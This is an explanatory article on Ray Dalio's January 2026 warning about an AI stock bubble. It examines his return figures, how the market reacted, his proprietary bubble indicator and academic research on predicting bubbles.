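# Ray Dalio's January 2026 warning that the AI stock boom was in the early stages of a bubble

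## What Dalio wrote on 5 January 2026 and how markets reacted

On 5 January 2026 the American investor Ray Dalio wrote that the boom in artificial intelligence was "now in the early stages of a bubble". He made the remark in a long review of the past financial year, which he posted on the social media platform X. Dalio co-founded Bridgewater Associates in 1975, and it grew into the world's largest hedge fund (a private fund that invests for institutions and wealthy people). Fortune (2026) reported that month that he had sold his stake and left the board in 2025, and that Nir Bar Dea had run the firm since 2023. Dalio's warnings carry weight partly because he says that studying the 1930s enabled him to anticipate the financial crisis of 2008.

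In finance, a bubble is a rise in prices to a level too high to last. People who accept that definition still disagree about how to recognise a bubble before it ends, because a high price may also reflect profits that a company really will earn. Dalio has his own "bubble indicator". It tracks who owns the assets, how buyers finance them and how expensive they are, according to investingLive's *Dalio warns of swelling market bubble and 'ticking time bomb' U.S. deficit* (2025).

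Most of the argument over AI stocks concerns the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. The index weights each company by its market value (share price times number of shares), so a few giants can move it more than hundreds of smaller companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla, which investors call the Magnificent Seven, made up about a third of the index's value in 2025. Nvidia, which sells the chips at the centre of the AI boom, was the largest.

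Investors usually start with the price-earnings ratio (P/E) to judge whether a share is expensive. This is the share price divided by the company's yearly profit per share, so a $200 share in a company that earns $10 a share has a P/E of 20. The price can rise because the company earns more or because investors pay more for each dollar it earns. The second kind of rise needs more explaining, and people tend to look for a bubble there.

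### A long review with one sentence on AI

Dalio began his post, *2025* (2026), by disagreeing with other investors about the biggest story of the year. Most people, he wrote, thought it was US stocks, and AI stocks in particular, because they saw them as the best investment. He thought the bigger story was the falling value of money, above all the dollar, and the failure of US stocks to keep up with gold and foreign stocks. He then discussed bonds, company profits, private investments, the Trump administration's economic policy, the coming elections, international relations and the climate. He covered technology last of the five "forces" he uses to organise his view of the world, and gave it two sentences.

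The warning is an aside in the first of the two sentences. The main claim there is that the AI boom "had a big effect on everything", and the words about a bubble only describe the boom. In the second sentence, Dalio promised to explain soon what his bubble indicators were showing. The post itself gives no indicator readings, no date for a fall and no list of companies with overpriced shares.

Dalio judged that valuations looked stretched, with P/E ratios high and credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay) low. He put the long-term return he expected from stocks at about 4.7% a year, slightly less than bonds were paying. He also expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to lean towards lower interest rates under its next chair, which he wrote would support prices and "inflate bubbles". Taken together with "early stages", this reads more like a forecast that prices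 could go on rising than that they were about to fall.

He was blunter about other assets. He found long-term bonds unappealing, and he said that most people did not believe the stated valuations in venture capital and private equity, where funds buy stakes in companies that do not trade on an exchange. His firmest prediction of a loss concerned these holdings, which he thought would obviously come under pressure as the funds refinanced their debts at higher interest rates.

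News reports reversed this order. Saini (2026) led the Reuters report *AI boom is in early bubble phase, Bridgewater founder Ray Dalio says* with the AI remark and covered gold and foreign stocks further down. A day later, Bove (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Ray Dalio says AI is in 'the early stages of a bubble'* that investors should brace for a collision between high-flying shares and reality. Both quoted Dalio accurately, but they put a passing remark in their headlines, and many people will have seen the post only in that form.

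### The returns of 2025, in dollars and in gold

Dalio's figures for the S&P 500 are total returns, which include dividends as well as changes in share prices. On that measure, the S&P 500 returned 18% in 2025 and gold, which pays no dividend, returned 65%. Dalio wrote that gold had outperformed by 47%, meaning 47 percentage points. The gap is smaller as a ratio, since $100 in gold became $165, about 40% more than the $118 that $100 in the index became.

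He then valued the stocks in gold instead of dollars. If $100 bought one small bar of gold at the start of the year, the same bar cost $165 by the end. The $118 from the stock investment then bought 118/165 of a bar, or about 0.715, so an investor who counts wealth in gold lost a little over 28%. Dalio used the same method to give results for several currencies.

| Measured in | Change in the dollar, 2025 | Return on the S&P 500 | Return on 10-year US government bonds |
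|---|---|---|---|
| US dollars | – | 18% | 9% |
| Japanese yen | −0.3% | 17% | 9% |
| Chinese renminbi | −4% | 13% | 5% |
| Euros | −12% | 4% | −4% |
| Swiss francs | −13% | 3% | −4% |
| Gold | −39% | −28% | −34% |

The arithmetic is correct. US shares gained 18% in dollars, but the dollar lost 12% against the euro. A German saver who held US shares without insuring against currency moves therefore gained only about 4% in euros, because 1.18 × 0.88 is 1.04.

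The last row reflects Dalio's view of gold as a kind of money, whose rise he reads as a fall in every ordinary currency. Yet his numbers imply that gold rose about 45% in euros, so the dollar's weakness accounts for only part of the 65% rise. The rest could equally mean that gold itself became more valuable. The S&P 500's 28% loss "in gold terms" is useful for comparing the index with gold as an investment, but it does not show that the index lost any buying power, since few people pay for rent or food in gold.

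Returns on foreign stocks support his case more clearly. In 2025, European shares beat American ones by 23 percentage points, Chinese shares by 21, British by 19 and Japanese by 10, while emerging-market stocks returned 34%. The two parts of his argument overlap somewhat, since an American who owns European shares gains from a rise in the euro regardless of how the shares perform. Still, despite the AI boom, the United States was not the best stock market to own that year.

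Dalio's post said the S&P 500 rose 18%, while Bove's press report said 16%. Dalio included dividends, whereas Bove gave only the change in price, as newspapers normally do.

Dalio also split the 18% into its sources. Company earnings grew by 12%, the P/E rose by about 5%, and dividends added about 1%. These figures do not quite match, because price is earnings times P/E, and 1.12 × 1.05 would give a price rise of nearly 18% before any dividend. A price rise of 16% on earnings growth of 12% implies that the P/E rose by closer to 4%. The difference is small, and Dalio noted in a footnote that the earnings figures were estimates until companies had reported their fourth quarter. With either P/E figure, about two thirds of the year's return came from higher profits, and less than a third from investors paying more for each dollar of profit.

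Earnings grew 12%, so the 16% rise in prices looks less like a speculative bubble than it would have if profits had been flat. Dalio put earnings growth at 22% for the Magnificent Seven and 9% for the other 493 companies, and said the second figure went against popular belief. He attributed the overall 12% to a 7% increase in sales and a 5.3% increase in profit margins, the share of sales that companies keep as profit. He thought a significant part of the increase in margins came from more efficient technology, but said he could not see the numbers to be sure.

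A market can start a year expensive and stay so while profits grow, so none of this settles whether prices were too high. Dalio's growth rates do suggest that investors were paying noticeably more for a dollar of profit at the Magnificent Seven than at the other companies, though he did not draw that conclusion. Growth of 22% for the seven and 9% for the rest averages to 12% only if the seven earned roughly a quarter of the index's profits, yet they made up a third of its value. Investors presumably paid more because they expected those profits to keep growing faster. The estimate is rough because the inputs are rounded.

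### What he had said before

The January post was at least the fifth time in twelve months that Dalio had spoken of a bubble in AI or technology stocks.

- **27 January 2025, Financial Times.** Dalio said that high prices together with the risk of higher interest rates could "prick the bubble", and found the cycle very similar to that of 1998 and 1999, as Investing.com relates in *Wall St's AI bubble resembles run-up to dotcom crash* (2025).
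- **28 October 2025, CNBC, from a conference in Riyadh.** He saw "a lot of bubble stuff going on", according to CNBC's *Ray Dalio says a risky AI market bubble is forming* (2025), but thought that bubbles do not really pop until monetary policy tightens.
- **20 November 2025, CNBC.** He said that markets were definitely in a bubble, that nothing had pricked it yet, and that investors should not sell for that reason alone. Pringle (2025), in *'Don't sell just because there's a bubble,' says Ray Dalio*, reported the interview for Fortune. On the same day he published a long essay on X about how bubbles burst.
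- **December 2025, CNBC.** In an interview that Invezz (2025) covered on 8 December, mostly about the Gulf states as a centre for AI, he again placed the AI rally in bubble territory. Zakomoldina, in *The new Silicon Valley*, adds that he likened conditions to the bubble of 2000 and not to that of 1929.
- **5 January 2026, X.** He described the AI boom as "now in the early stages of a bubble".

Of Dalio's warnings since October, the January one is, if anything, the mildest. "Early stages" does not quite fit with his November interview, in which he called the situation "pretty clear" and put the market at about 80% of the way, on his own gauge, to the extremes of 1929 and 2000. He did not explain the change of phrase. He may have meant that much of the bubble was still to come, since he had also said in November that prices could go up a lot before it burst. He may equally have worded it loosely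 in a hurried paragraph. He made similar statements later in 2026, and in June, Fortune (2026) reported, he placed the market close to but not at its 2000 level.

The list also shows that the warnings give little indication of timing. The first came in January of a year in which the S&P 500 returned 18%.

Dalio's post gave no number for the bubble, so the press used an old one. Bove's article of 6 January repeated the "about 80%" figure and correctly dated it to the CNBC interview in November. Dalio published no new reading in January and said explicitly that he was putting the subject off, but a reader who skims such an article can easily think he had measured the bubble again.

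Another number attributed to Dalio, a 65% to 75% chance of a "meaningful correction" in AI-related stocks by the end of 2026, came from a chatbot. In November 2025 Dalio released a test version of "Digital Ray", a program trained on his books and speeches and supplied with recent articles, posts and interviews. It gave the range in one of its answers during an hour-long typed exchange with a Fortune reporter. *I chatted to Ray Dalio's AI doppelgänger* (2025), Pringle's account of the exchange, identifies the source in its title, but the rest of the headline changed the range to a 75% chance that the bubble bursts in 2026. That figure is the top of the range, and a burst bubble is a much larger event than a correction, which normally means a fall of about 10%.

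There are good reasons not to treat the program's output as Dalio's opinion. He had rated it "about 80% as good" as a conversation with him, a figure unrelated to the 80% on his bubble gauge. It was far more hopeful about government debt than he is, and it kept to its answer when the reporter quoted Dalio's contrary statements. To support its forecast, it cited the dotcom boom, the railway mania of the nineteenth century and doubts about the accounting of AI investments, but Fortune reports no calculation behind the range. Four days before the article appeared, Dalio had declined to say when the bubble would end and had spoken only of what might prick it.

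### Prices in the week of the post

US shares did well in the week of 5 to 9 January. AI stocks should have fallen after the post if investors had taken it as news. The table draws on the *Weekly Wrap* (2026) from the market-news service Briefing.com, and takes Friday's index figures from the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 1/9/2026* (2026). The Nasdaq composite is weighted heavily towards technology, and the chip index is the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which follows makers of computer chips and chipmaking machines.

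| Day | S&P 500 | Nasdaq composite | Chip index | Other news that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 5 Jan | +0.6% | +0.7% | +1.1% | US capture of Venezuela's president; oil and bank shares jump |
| Tue 6 Jan | +0.6% | +0.7% | +2.8% | New Nvidia chips; strong forecast from the chipmaker Microchip |
| Wed 7 Jan | −0.3% | +0.2% | −1.0% | President Trump threatens dividends at defense companies; oil falls |
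| Thu 8 Jan | 0.0% | −0.5% | −1.8% | Trump calls for a $1.5 trillion military budget; oil rebounds |
| Fri 9 Jan | +0.6% | +0.8% | +2.7% | Jobs report: weak hiring, lower unemployment |

Over the five days, the S&P 500 gained 1.6% to finish at a record 6,966.28, and the Nasdaq gained 1.9%. Chipmakers, the companies most exposed to AI spending, rose 3.7%, and Reuters (2026) credited them with driving Friday's record.

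Nvidia's shares did less well, slipping 0.4% on Monday and 0.5% on Tuesday, rising 1.0% on Wednesday and falling 2.2% on Thursday, which left them about 2% below where they had begun the week. Nvidia fell on Monday although the market rose, but this is weak evidence that the post had an effect. Economists test for such effects by comparing a share's move after an announcement with the move they would expect from the market's that day, and checking whether the difference exceeds the share's ordinary daily noise. Nvidia's shortfall on Monday was about one percentage point, which is very little for a share that had swung by eight points within a single day in November.

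The price moves of individual companies do not fit a reaction to Dalio's warning either. A warning about AI stocks in general should have pushed them down together, but on Monday Apple lost 1.4% and the chipmaker Broadcom 1.2%, while Amazon gained 2.9%, Tesla 3.1% and the chip index 1.1%. On Tuesday, the day after the post, Sandisk had the largest gain in the market, 27.6%, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Sandisk makes data-storage hardware and owed its rise to demand from AI.

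Reuters' *Wall Street ends mixed as tech dips, defense stocks rally* (2026) attributed Thursday's fall in Nvidia and other technology shares to investors becoming "more finicky" about AI-related stocks after years of outsized gains. That is close to Dalio's concern, but the fall came three days after his post, many investors had held the same worry since the autumn, and chip shares more than recovered the day's loss on Friday. Investors were also moving money that week into smaller companies, retailers and housebuilders, and the Russell 2000, an index of smaller US companies, rose 4.6%. This shift is consistent with investors tiring of the technology giants, but also with growing confidence in the wider economy, which is how Briefing.com interpreted it.

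### The fall of 20 November 2025

The best case for a "Dalio effect" comes from the day of his November interview with CNBC. Nvidia had reported quarterly revenue of $57 billion the evening before, up 62% from a year earlier, and its shares opened sharply higher. They rose by as much as about 5%, but were down 1% when Fortune published *Nvidia turns negative after Ray Dalio warns the latest market boom is* (Roytburg, 2025) at 1:53 p.m. New York time. They closed down 3.2%. The S&P 500 went from a gain of 1.9% to a loss of 1.6%, and the chip index ended 4.8% lower.

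The word "after" in such a headline gives the order of events correctly, but it encourages readers to infer a cause. Roytburg was more careful in the article itself, mentioning mixed economic data and uncertainty about the Federal Reserve before Dalio, and did not say when the interview aired. According to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2025), stocks peaked just before 11 o'clock and then fell, at first as traders took profits on the morning's large gains. Linking the interview to the reversal would require comparing its exact broadcast time with minute-by-minute prices, and even a perfect match would not rule out the morning's other news as a cause.

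The government had published a delayed jobs report for September, which showed more hiring than economists expected and slightly higher unemployment. Traders put the chance of an interest rate cut in December at about 40%, up from 30% the day before. An Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2025) did not mention Dalio. It attributed investors' nervousness to two worries that had been building for weeks, that AI shares had risen too far and that the Federal Reserve might be done cutting rates. The selling also reached well beyond AI. Bitcoin was below $87,000, down from nearly $125,000 a month earlier, and consumer staples was the only one of the S&P 500's eleven sectors to close higher.

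Dalio's remarks that day were also an unlikely trigger for a rush to sell. He told viewers that a lot could go up before the bubble burst, and advised against selling just because there was one. Investors' mood was already turning, and he may have added to that, but any effect he had cannot be measured separately from other causes.

Coincidences of this sort arise easily. On 27 January 2025, the day the Financial Times published its interview with Dalio, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value, far more than on 20 November. Hardly anyone attributed that fall to Dalio, because investors had a more obvious explanation in DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model that seemed to match American rivals at a fraction of their cost.

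## How Dalio measures a bubble

Dalio's bubble indicator combines six measures into one reading for a whole market. He applies it to stocks, property and commodities. The fullest account is his February 2021 Bridgewater article, *Stock Market Bubble*. Each measure draws on several statistics. For the stock market, Bridgewater calculates these for each company, combines them into a score for each stock, and then combines the scores into a reading for the market. The scale runs up to 100, the reading for both 1929 and 2000.

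### The six measures

The first measure compares prices with traditional yardsticks of value. Dalio's example is the present value of the cash an asset will produce, which is the sum an investor would need to invest today at current interest rates to end up with the same cash. At an interest rate of 4%, $104 due in a year has a present value of $100. Someone who pays $102 for it will earn less than the going rate, and someone who pays $110 will lose money unless another buyer pays even more. Nobody knows how much cash shares will produce, so the measure depends partly on forecasts, and shares look cheaper than they are if those forecasts are too optimistic. In his 2024 article *Are We in a Stock Market Bubble*, Dalio acknowledged that he was relying on analysts' estimates of the growth AI would bring, and that this lowered his confidence.

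The second measure is how much earnings must grow for stocks to return more than bonds. Suppose a ten-year government bond yields 4% a year, so that $100 becomes $148 over the decade if the holder reinvests the interest at the same rate. To match the bond, a $100 stock that pays no dividend must also be worth $148 in ten years. If investors value the stock at a P/E of 20 then, it will need earnings of $7.40 per share.

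| | Starting P/E of 20 | Starting P/E of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings now, per $100 of stock | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| Earnings needed in ten years | $7.40 | $7.40 |
| Growth needed each year | 4% | 11.5% |

The required annual growth rate is (1 + bond yield) × (starting P/E ÷ final P/E)^(1/10) − 1. For the more expensive stock, that is 1.04 × 2^(1/10) − 1, or about 11.5%.

Many individual companies have tripled their profits in ten years, but all companies together would struggle to do so. Tripling requires growth of about 11.5% a year. If the economy grew by 5% a year in dollar terms, profits would nearly double their share of it within the decade. Dalio is referring to this kind of growth when he writes of "unsustainable conditions". His own example is investors who expect past growth to continue late in an economic cycle, when businesses are running out of capacity to sustain it.

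The growth each stock needs depends heavily on the bond yield. At a yield of 1%, the two stocks need growth of only 1% and 8.2%. This is why Dalio could write in February 2021, when interest rates were very low, that stocks were expensive for the returns they offered but not extremely expensive compared with bonds. The growth needed also depends heavily on the final P/E. If investors still pay 40 times earnings in ten years, the more expensive stock needs growth of only 4%, the same as the cheaper one. Bridgewater does not disclose its assumptions.

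Dalio's third measure is new buyers entering the market. He worries about a rush of them because rising prices have usually attracted them and they tend to be unsophisticated. He has made the same complaint about the AI boom. In August, *Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported on a podcast in which he pointed to inexperienced investors buying leveraged exchange-traded funds and said, "It's more like they're crapshooting." These funds use borrowing or derivatives to multiply the market's daily moves.

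The fourth measure is how widespread optimism has become. Dalio sees optimism as a danger because he reasons that bullish investors have mostly bought already, so they have less money left to push prices up and more shares they could sell. He also looks at initial public offerings. In early 2021 the market for these was the hottest since 2000, partly because of SPACs, shell companies that raise money from the public and then merge with a private business, which lets the business go public with fewer regulatory hurdles.

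The fifth measure is borrowing. An investor who buys $100 of shares with $50 of her own money and $50 from a lender loses 60% of her own money if the shares fall by 30%. If the lender then asks for repayment, she has to sell, whatever she thinks the shares are worth, and her selling pushes the price down further. In 2021 and 2022, Dalio also counted options as a form of borrowing. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and for a small outlay she gains or loses as if she owned far more stock.

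The sixth measure covers purchases that buyers make unusually far ahead, either to speculate on rising prices or to protect themselves against them. For example, a manufacturer might stockpile copper because its price is rising. This is harder to apply to stocks, so Dalio looks mainly at companies' capital spending and takeovers. Heavy spending suggests that businesses expect today's demand to continue far into the future, and if they are wrong, they will be left with capacity they cannot use. The measure matters a great deal for AI because data centres are this kind of purchase.

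### The readings from 2021 to 2024

Dalio gave figures for most of the six measures in the February 2021 article, in a 2022 post that the news platform Nordot republished, and in the 2024 article, which Yardeni QuickTakes' *Market Call* (2024) dates to 29 February. The figures are percentiles for the US stock market. Where he gave no number in the text, the table has his description.

| Measure | February 2021 | 2022, after the fall in technology stocks | February 2024 |
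|---|---|---|---|
| Price against traditional yardsticks | 82 | 50 | 73 |
| Growth needed to beat bonds | 77 | 60 | 67 |
| New buyers | 95 | near the pre-Covid average | 55 |
| Bullish sentiment | 85 | significantly negative | neutral to slightly positive |
| Borrowing | just under 80 | 50 | 23 |
| Forward purchases | the lowest of the six | 40 | 38 |
| **Overall** | **77** | **40** | **52** |

The overall reading for 2021 hides large differences between companies. By Dalio's measures, about 5% of the 1,000 largest US companies were in a bubble, half the share at the peak of the dotcom boom. Most were young technology firms. The flood of new buyers and the heavy use of options were concentrated in those stocks. Capital spending had fallen in the pandemic, which lowered the overall reading.

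By January 2022, according to the post on Nordot, the market was "at the edge of a bubble", 70% of the way to the extremes of the late 1920s and late 1990s. Newer technology companies such as Tesla and Roku were in an extreme bubble. When Dalio wrote again, his basket of bubble stocks had lost about a third of its value in a year, while the S&P 500 was roughly flat. The overall reading had dropped to 40. He did not take this as a signal to buy because, in his view, bubbles have usually overshot on the way down.

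In February 2024, fifteen months after the release of ChatGPT, Dalio concluded that the US market "doesn't look very bubbly". He called the Magnificent Seven, which had gained more than 80% since the start of 2023, a bit frothy. He based his argument mainly on a comparison of Nvidia with Cisco, the networking equipment maker that investors had treated as the great winner of the dotcom boom. Their share prices had risen along similar paths, but Nvidia traded at about 27 times the profit that analysts expected two years ahead, whereas Cisco had reached 100 times. Nvidia's earnings had grown along with its share price, and Dalio wrote that Bridgewater could check the orders behind the forecasts.

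In 2024, the reading for forward purchases was a modest 38 for the market as a whole, but the Magnificent Seven's capital spending was already at a record, both relative to their sales and as a share of the economy. That difference looks more important now than it did then. An average over thousands of companies can stay low even when seven of them are spending on an unprecedented scale.

### What "about 80%" meant

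At the end of October 2025, Dalio called the indicator "relatively high" and said that its components would take too long to explain, according to a transcript in Reportify's *Bridgewater founder Ray Dalio* (2025). He gave a figure on CNBC on 20 November. Gill's *Ray Dalio Reportedly Says We're 80% Into A Full-Blown 'AI Bubble'* quotes him as saying that US stocks were at "about 80% of where we were in those two historical periods", meaning 1929 and 2000.

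The 80% means that the indicator stood at 80% of its reading at the two great peaks. It is not an estimate of the probability or date of a crash, or of how far through its life the bubble was. It also doesn't mean that prices could rise by another quarter before they matched 1929, because only two of the six measures concern price. Gill's article applies the figure to the "U.S. economy" and its headline applies it to an "AI bubble", but the indicator covers the US stock market as a whole.

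The kind of scale he was using is less clear. In 2021 he gave the readings as percentiles, which are ranks. An adult of average height is at the 50th percentile but is much more than half as tall as the tallest person alive. If 80% is a percentile, US stocks had been in a more bubble-like state for about a fifth of the time since 1900, or some 25 years in all, so the reading would not be alarming. If it is a proportion of the peak level, as his words on CNBC suggest, such a reading could be much rarer. Dalio has described what seems to be the same indicator in both ways, which are easy to confuse because the peaks are at 100 on either scale.

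The inputs may have changed too. Gill lists them as borrowing, the money supply and the concentration of wealth, which is closer to the ratio of wealth to money that Dalio had begun to stress than to the six measures of 2021. In June 2026, *Ray Dalio warns the stock market is approaching 1929 and 2000 bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described them as sentiment, concentration and valuation. Reporters may have shortened a long list, but the figures of 52 in 2024 and 80 in 2025 may not be comparable.

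The "80% of the way" figure from November can be reconciled with the "early stages" of January 2026 because the indicator measures how extreme conditions are, while "early" refers to time. US computer hardware stocks, for example, had already doubled in two years by March 1999, and they more than doubled again before they peaked. The November figure covered the whole market and the January phrase only the AI boom, but that difference explains little, because one would expect AI stocks to score higher than the market. Dalio did not keep using the phrase. In August he called a bubble "a degree thing" rather than something that is either there or not. By October he was calling AI a classic bubble that was close to bursting, according to IANS's *AI is a 'classic bubble' nearing burst* (2026).

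Dalio promised in January to explain the indicator, but he does not appear to have done so. He mentioned it again in June but gave no number and no breakdown by measure to compare with those from 2021 and 2024.

### How well the indicator has worked

Dalio treats the formula as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the calculation. If the overall reading were a plain average of the six measures, forward purchases would have stood at about 44 in 2021 and sentiment at about 56 in 2024, both consistent with his descriptions. The 2022 figures would fit a plain average only if sentiment was near the very bottom of its range. Other weightings would also fit, though an indicator with more weight on capital spending would presumably have risen faster during the AI boom than one with more weight on household borrowing.

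The readings of 100 for 1929 and 2000 are weaker evidence than they look, because Dalio chose his criteria when he already knew how both episodes had ended. He wrote in 2022 that he had set them down about ten years earlier. An indicator built this way should be expected to flag both episodes. Dalio also acknowledged in 2024 that his data on new buyers and some other measures do not go back to the 1920s, and that for new buyers he relied on accounts from the time.

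The readings he has published since 2021 are a fairer test, although there are only a few of them. The companies on his list of bubble stocks fell by a third while the S&P 500 stayed flat, which supports his claim that the indicator is fairly good at predicting which stocks will do better than others over three to five years. The 2024 reading of 52 also holds up, as no crash followed.

The indicator did much worse on timing. US stocks kept rising for almost a year after the reading of 77 in February 2021. The S&P 500 then fell by roughly 25% between January and October 2022, after the reading had dropped to 70. After a reading of 80% in November 2025, the index set records in January 2026 and again in October. This record limits how investors can use the indicator, but it doesn't contradict Dalio, who called it "precarious" in 2021 to time the market with the indicator and wrote that it shows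 only what neighbourhood stocks are in.

High readings are also fairly common. In 2021, when the indicator stood at 77, ForexLive's *Dalio gauge shows equity markets frothy but not in a bubble* noted that it had been higher at least 14 times since 1920. Only two of those times were 1929 and 2000. ForexLive took Dalio to mean that the market as a whole was not in a bubble. In January 2022 Dalio put the market at the edge of a bubble, with a reading of 70, and in November 2025 he put it inside one, with a reading of 80. If these numbers are on the same scale, the 2025 reading was only three points above the one ForexLive called frothy. Dalio has never published a threshold, so his verdict depends on his judgment as well as the data.

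Dalio told CNBC, in the interview that Pringle covered, that high readings are followed by poor returns over the next ten years. This claim is more modest than a crash forecast and more plausible, since a buyer who pays a high price for a given stream of profits will earn less from it. It is also hard to test, because only twelve complete, separate decades have passed since 1900 and the indicator was near its maximum in very few of them. Monthly data would provide more than a thousand observations, but almost all of them would cover overlapping periods.

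### Fama's objection and "Bubbles for Fama"

The economist Eugene Fama has raised an objection that would apply to any indicator of this kind. Fama, who shared the Nobel Prize in 2013, is known for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect all available information. In his Nobel lecture he defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". The important word is "predictable". In a 2016 debate filmed by Chicago Booth Review, he asked for a systematic way to identify bubbles before they end, and said that nobody's statistical tests had supplied one. He thinks people recognise bubbles afterwards because hindsight makes it easy.

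Fama's example was "irrational exuberance", a phrase that Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, made famous in December 1996. Stock prices then doubled, and Fama said the market never fell back to its level at the time of the warning. This is true if dividends are reinvested, but the S&P 500 itself briefly fell below its December 1996 level in March 2009.

Fama is just as sceptical of people who make successful calls. In WNIN's *What's a Bubble* (2013), he complained that after a crash, reporters find somebody who predicted it but never check that person's other predictions to see whether it was luck. He suggested about ten correct calls in a row as a reasonable standard. The point applies to Dalio, whose reputation owes a good deal to 2008. Yardeni QuickTakes recalled in 2024 that Dalio had sounded "quite bearish" on CNBC the previous September, five months before his own indicator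 gave a middling reading.

The behavioural economist Richard Thaler, Fama's opponent in the debate, answered with a case in which anyone could see the true value. A fund with the ticker symbol CUBA owned no Cuban assets, and its shares normally cost 10% to 15% less than the investments it held. When President Obama announced warmer relations with Cuba, the shares jumped to 70% more than those investments were worth. Fama called this an anecdote. Thaler conceded that he could only suspect a bubble, not prove one, in something like the property market, where nobody can observe the true value. Nobody can observe the true value of shares in AI companies either, because it depends on profits years ahead.

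Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) responded to Fama's challenge in *Bubbles for Fama*. They looked for every US industry since 1928 whose shares had returned at least 100% in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They then tracked each industry for two more years, and counted a fall of 40% or more from any point in that period as a crash. They found 40 such booms, of which 21 crashed. To check the result, they repeated the analysis on industries in other countries from 1987 to 2012 and tried different thresholds for the rise.

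| Two-year rise, in total and relative to the market | US booms | Share that crashed | Foreign booms | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% or more | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% or more | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% or more | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% or more | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |
| Any two-year period, for comparison | – | 14% | – | 24% |

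Fama is right about average returns. The 21 US industries that crashed lost 42% on average over the two years, and the 19 others gained 46%. The average return across all 40 was almost exactly zero, so an investor who sold every industry that had doubled would have gained nothing on average. But he is wrong if he means that investors can learn nothing from a boom, because the risk of a crash rises steeply with the size of the boom. Selling as soon as an industry qualified as a boom was still expensive, because even in the industries that crashed, prices rose another 30% before peaking about six months later.

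Greenwood and colleagues also looked for features that distinguish booms that crash from those that do not, which is close to the purpose of Dalio's indicator. Crashes were more likely when price swings had grown, more companies were issuing shares, newer firms had risen faster than older ones, the rise had accelerated and the whole market's P/E had gone up. Several of these resemble Dalio's signs, especially the share issuance and high valuations. Heavy trading was as common in the booms that did not crash. They did not test borrowing, on which Dalio puts great weight. They admit that 40 cases are few, and the cases are not independent, because several belong to the same two episodes, the late 1920s and the late 1990s.

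Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, extended the test to 2024 and repeated it on data from 1871 to 1938. They again found that returns after a boom were about average and that crashes were more frequent. The two studies disagree on whether a further boom also becomes more likely, which matters to anyone thinking of selling. Greenwood and colleagues found no greater chance of one. Goetzmann and colleagues, who looked at industries that had doubled within a year, found that further booms and crashes both became more likely.

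These frequencies are for industries and shouldn't be applied to the S&P 500, which returned 18% in 2025, far below the pace needed to double in two years. There is much less evidence for the market as a whole. Goetzmann and colleagues counted only 65 months in 232 years in which US stocks had doubled over the previous three years. Within five years, stocks had doubled again in 7 of those cases and lost the entire gain in 10. Many of the three-year periods overlap and may come from just a few historical episodes, and Goetzmann and colleagues warn that odds calculated from so few cases are "anecdote, not evidence".

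## Why Dalio expects bubbles to burst when investors need cash

Dalio argues that a bubble bursts when shareholders need cash and have to sell, and that high prices alone are not enough to burst it. He made this argument in "The Big Dangers of Big Bubbles with Big Wealth Gaps", an essay he posted on X on 20 November 2025. Wallstreetcn's *Dalio interprets "When will the bubble burst"* (2025) reproduces the essay in full.

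### Wealth and money

Dalio uses "wealth" to mean the quoted value of what people own and "money" to mean what they can spend. His example is a startup that sells $50 million of its shares at a price that values the whole company at $1 billion. The buyers have paid for 5% of the company, and the other 95% now counts as $950 million of wealth for the founder, although nobody has paid that price for it. Publicly traded shares work the same way, because the latest trade sets the value of all of them. If a company has a billion shares and the price rises from $100 to $101, its owners are $1 billion richer on paper, even if only a few thousand shares changed hands.

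In a December 2025 podcast, Dalio added that nobody would pay $1 billion for the whole startup (The Singju Post, 2025). This is too strong as a general rule, since a company that takes over a listed rival normally pays more than the market price. It is more plausible for startups, because their latest investors often have the right to get their money back first if someone buys the company, which makes their shares worth more than the founder's.

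The founder cannot spend the $950 million until she sells shares or collects income from them. Roytburg quotes Dalio's original wording: "Financial wealth is of no value unless converted into money to spend."

Credit lets wealth outgrow money. If people could buy shares only with money they already had, they would have to spend less on something else, and its price would tend to fall. A buyer who borrows doesn't have to cut other spending right away, so share prices can rise without other prices falling. The higher price then makes the shares better security for the next loan. But the borrower still has to repay in money, and if the shares don't produce enough income to cover the payments, she has to sell some of them.

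Dalio writes that anyone can create credit easily but only central banks can create money. Economists usually count bank deposits as money, and a commercial bank creates a new deposit whenever it lends, so by their definition commercial banks create money too. A weaker version of his point still holds, because banks can stop lending just when borrowers most need it, and then only the central bank can make up the shortfall.

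### The example of 1927 to 1933

Dalio's main historical case is the American stock boom of the late 1920s. People borrowed to buy shares, the shares rose, and the gains drew in more borrowers. The demand for loans pushed interest rates up, and the Federal Reserve let them rise. Borrowers then had to sell shares to repay their debts, and prices fell. Some borrowers defaulted, the shares that secured other loans lost value, and lenders cut back on lending, which forced more borrowers to sell.

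Collateral requirements can speed up such a fall. Suppose a lender insists that a loan never exceed 60% of the value of the shares behind it, and an investor owns $100 of shares and owes $50. If the shares drop to $80, she must sell $5 of them to pay down the loan, leaving $45 of debt against $75 of shares. If they drop straight to $70, she must sell $20. The second drop is 50% larger than the first but forces four times as much selling.

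In Dalio's account, the shortage of money ended in 1933, when President Roosevelt broke the government's promise to exchange dollars for gold at a fixed price. The central bank printed money, and the price of gold rose by about 70%. This made debts easier to repay, pushed up asset prices and stimulated the economy.

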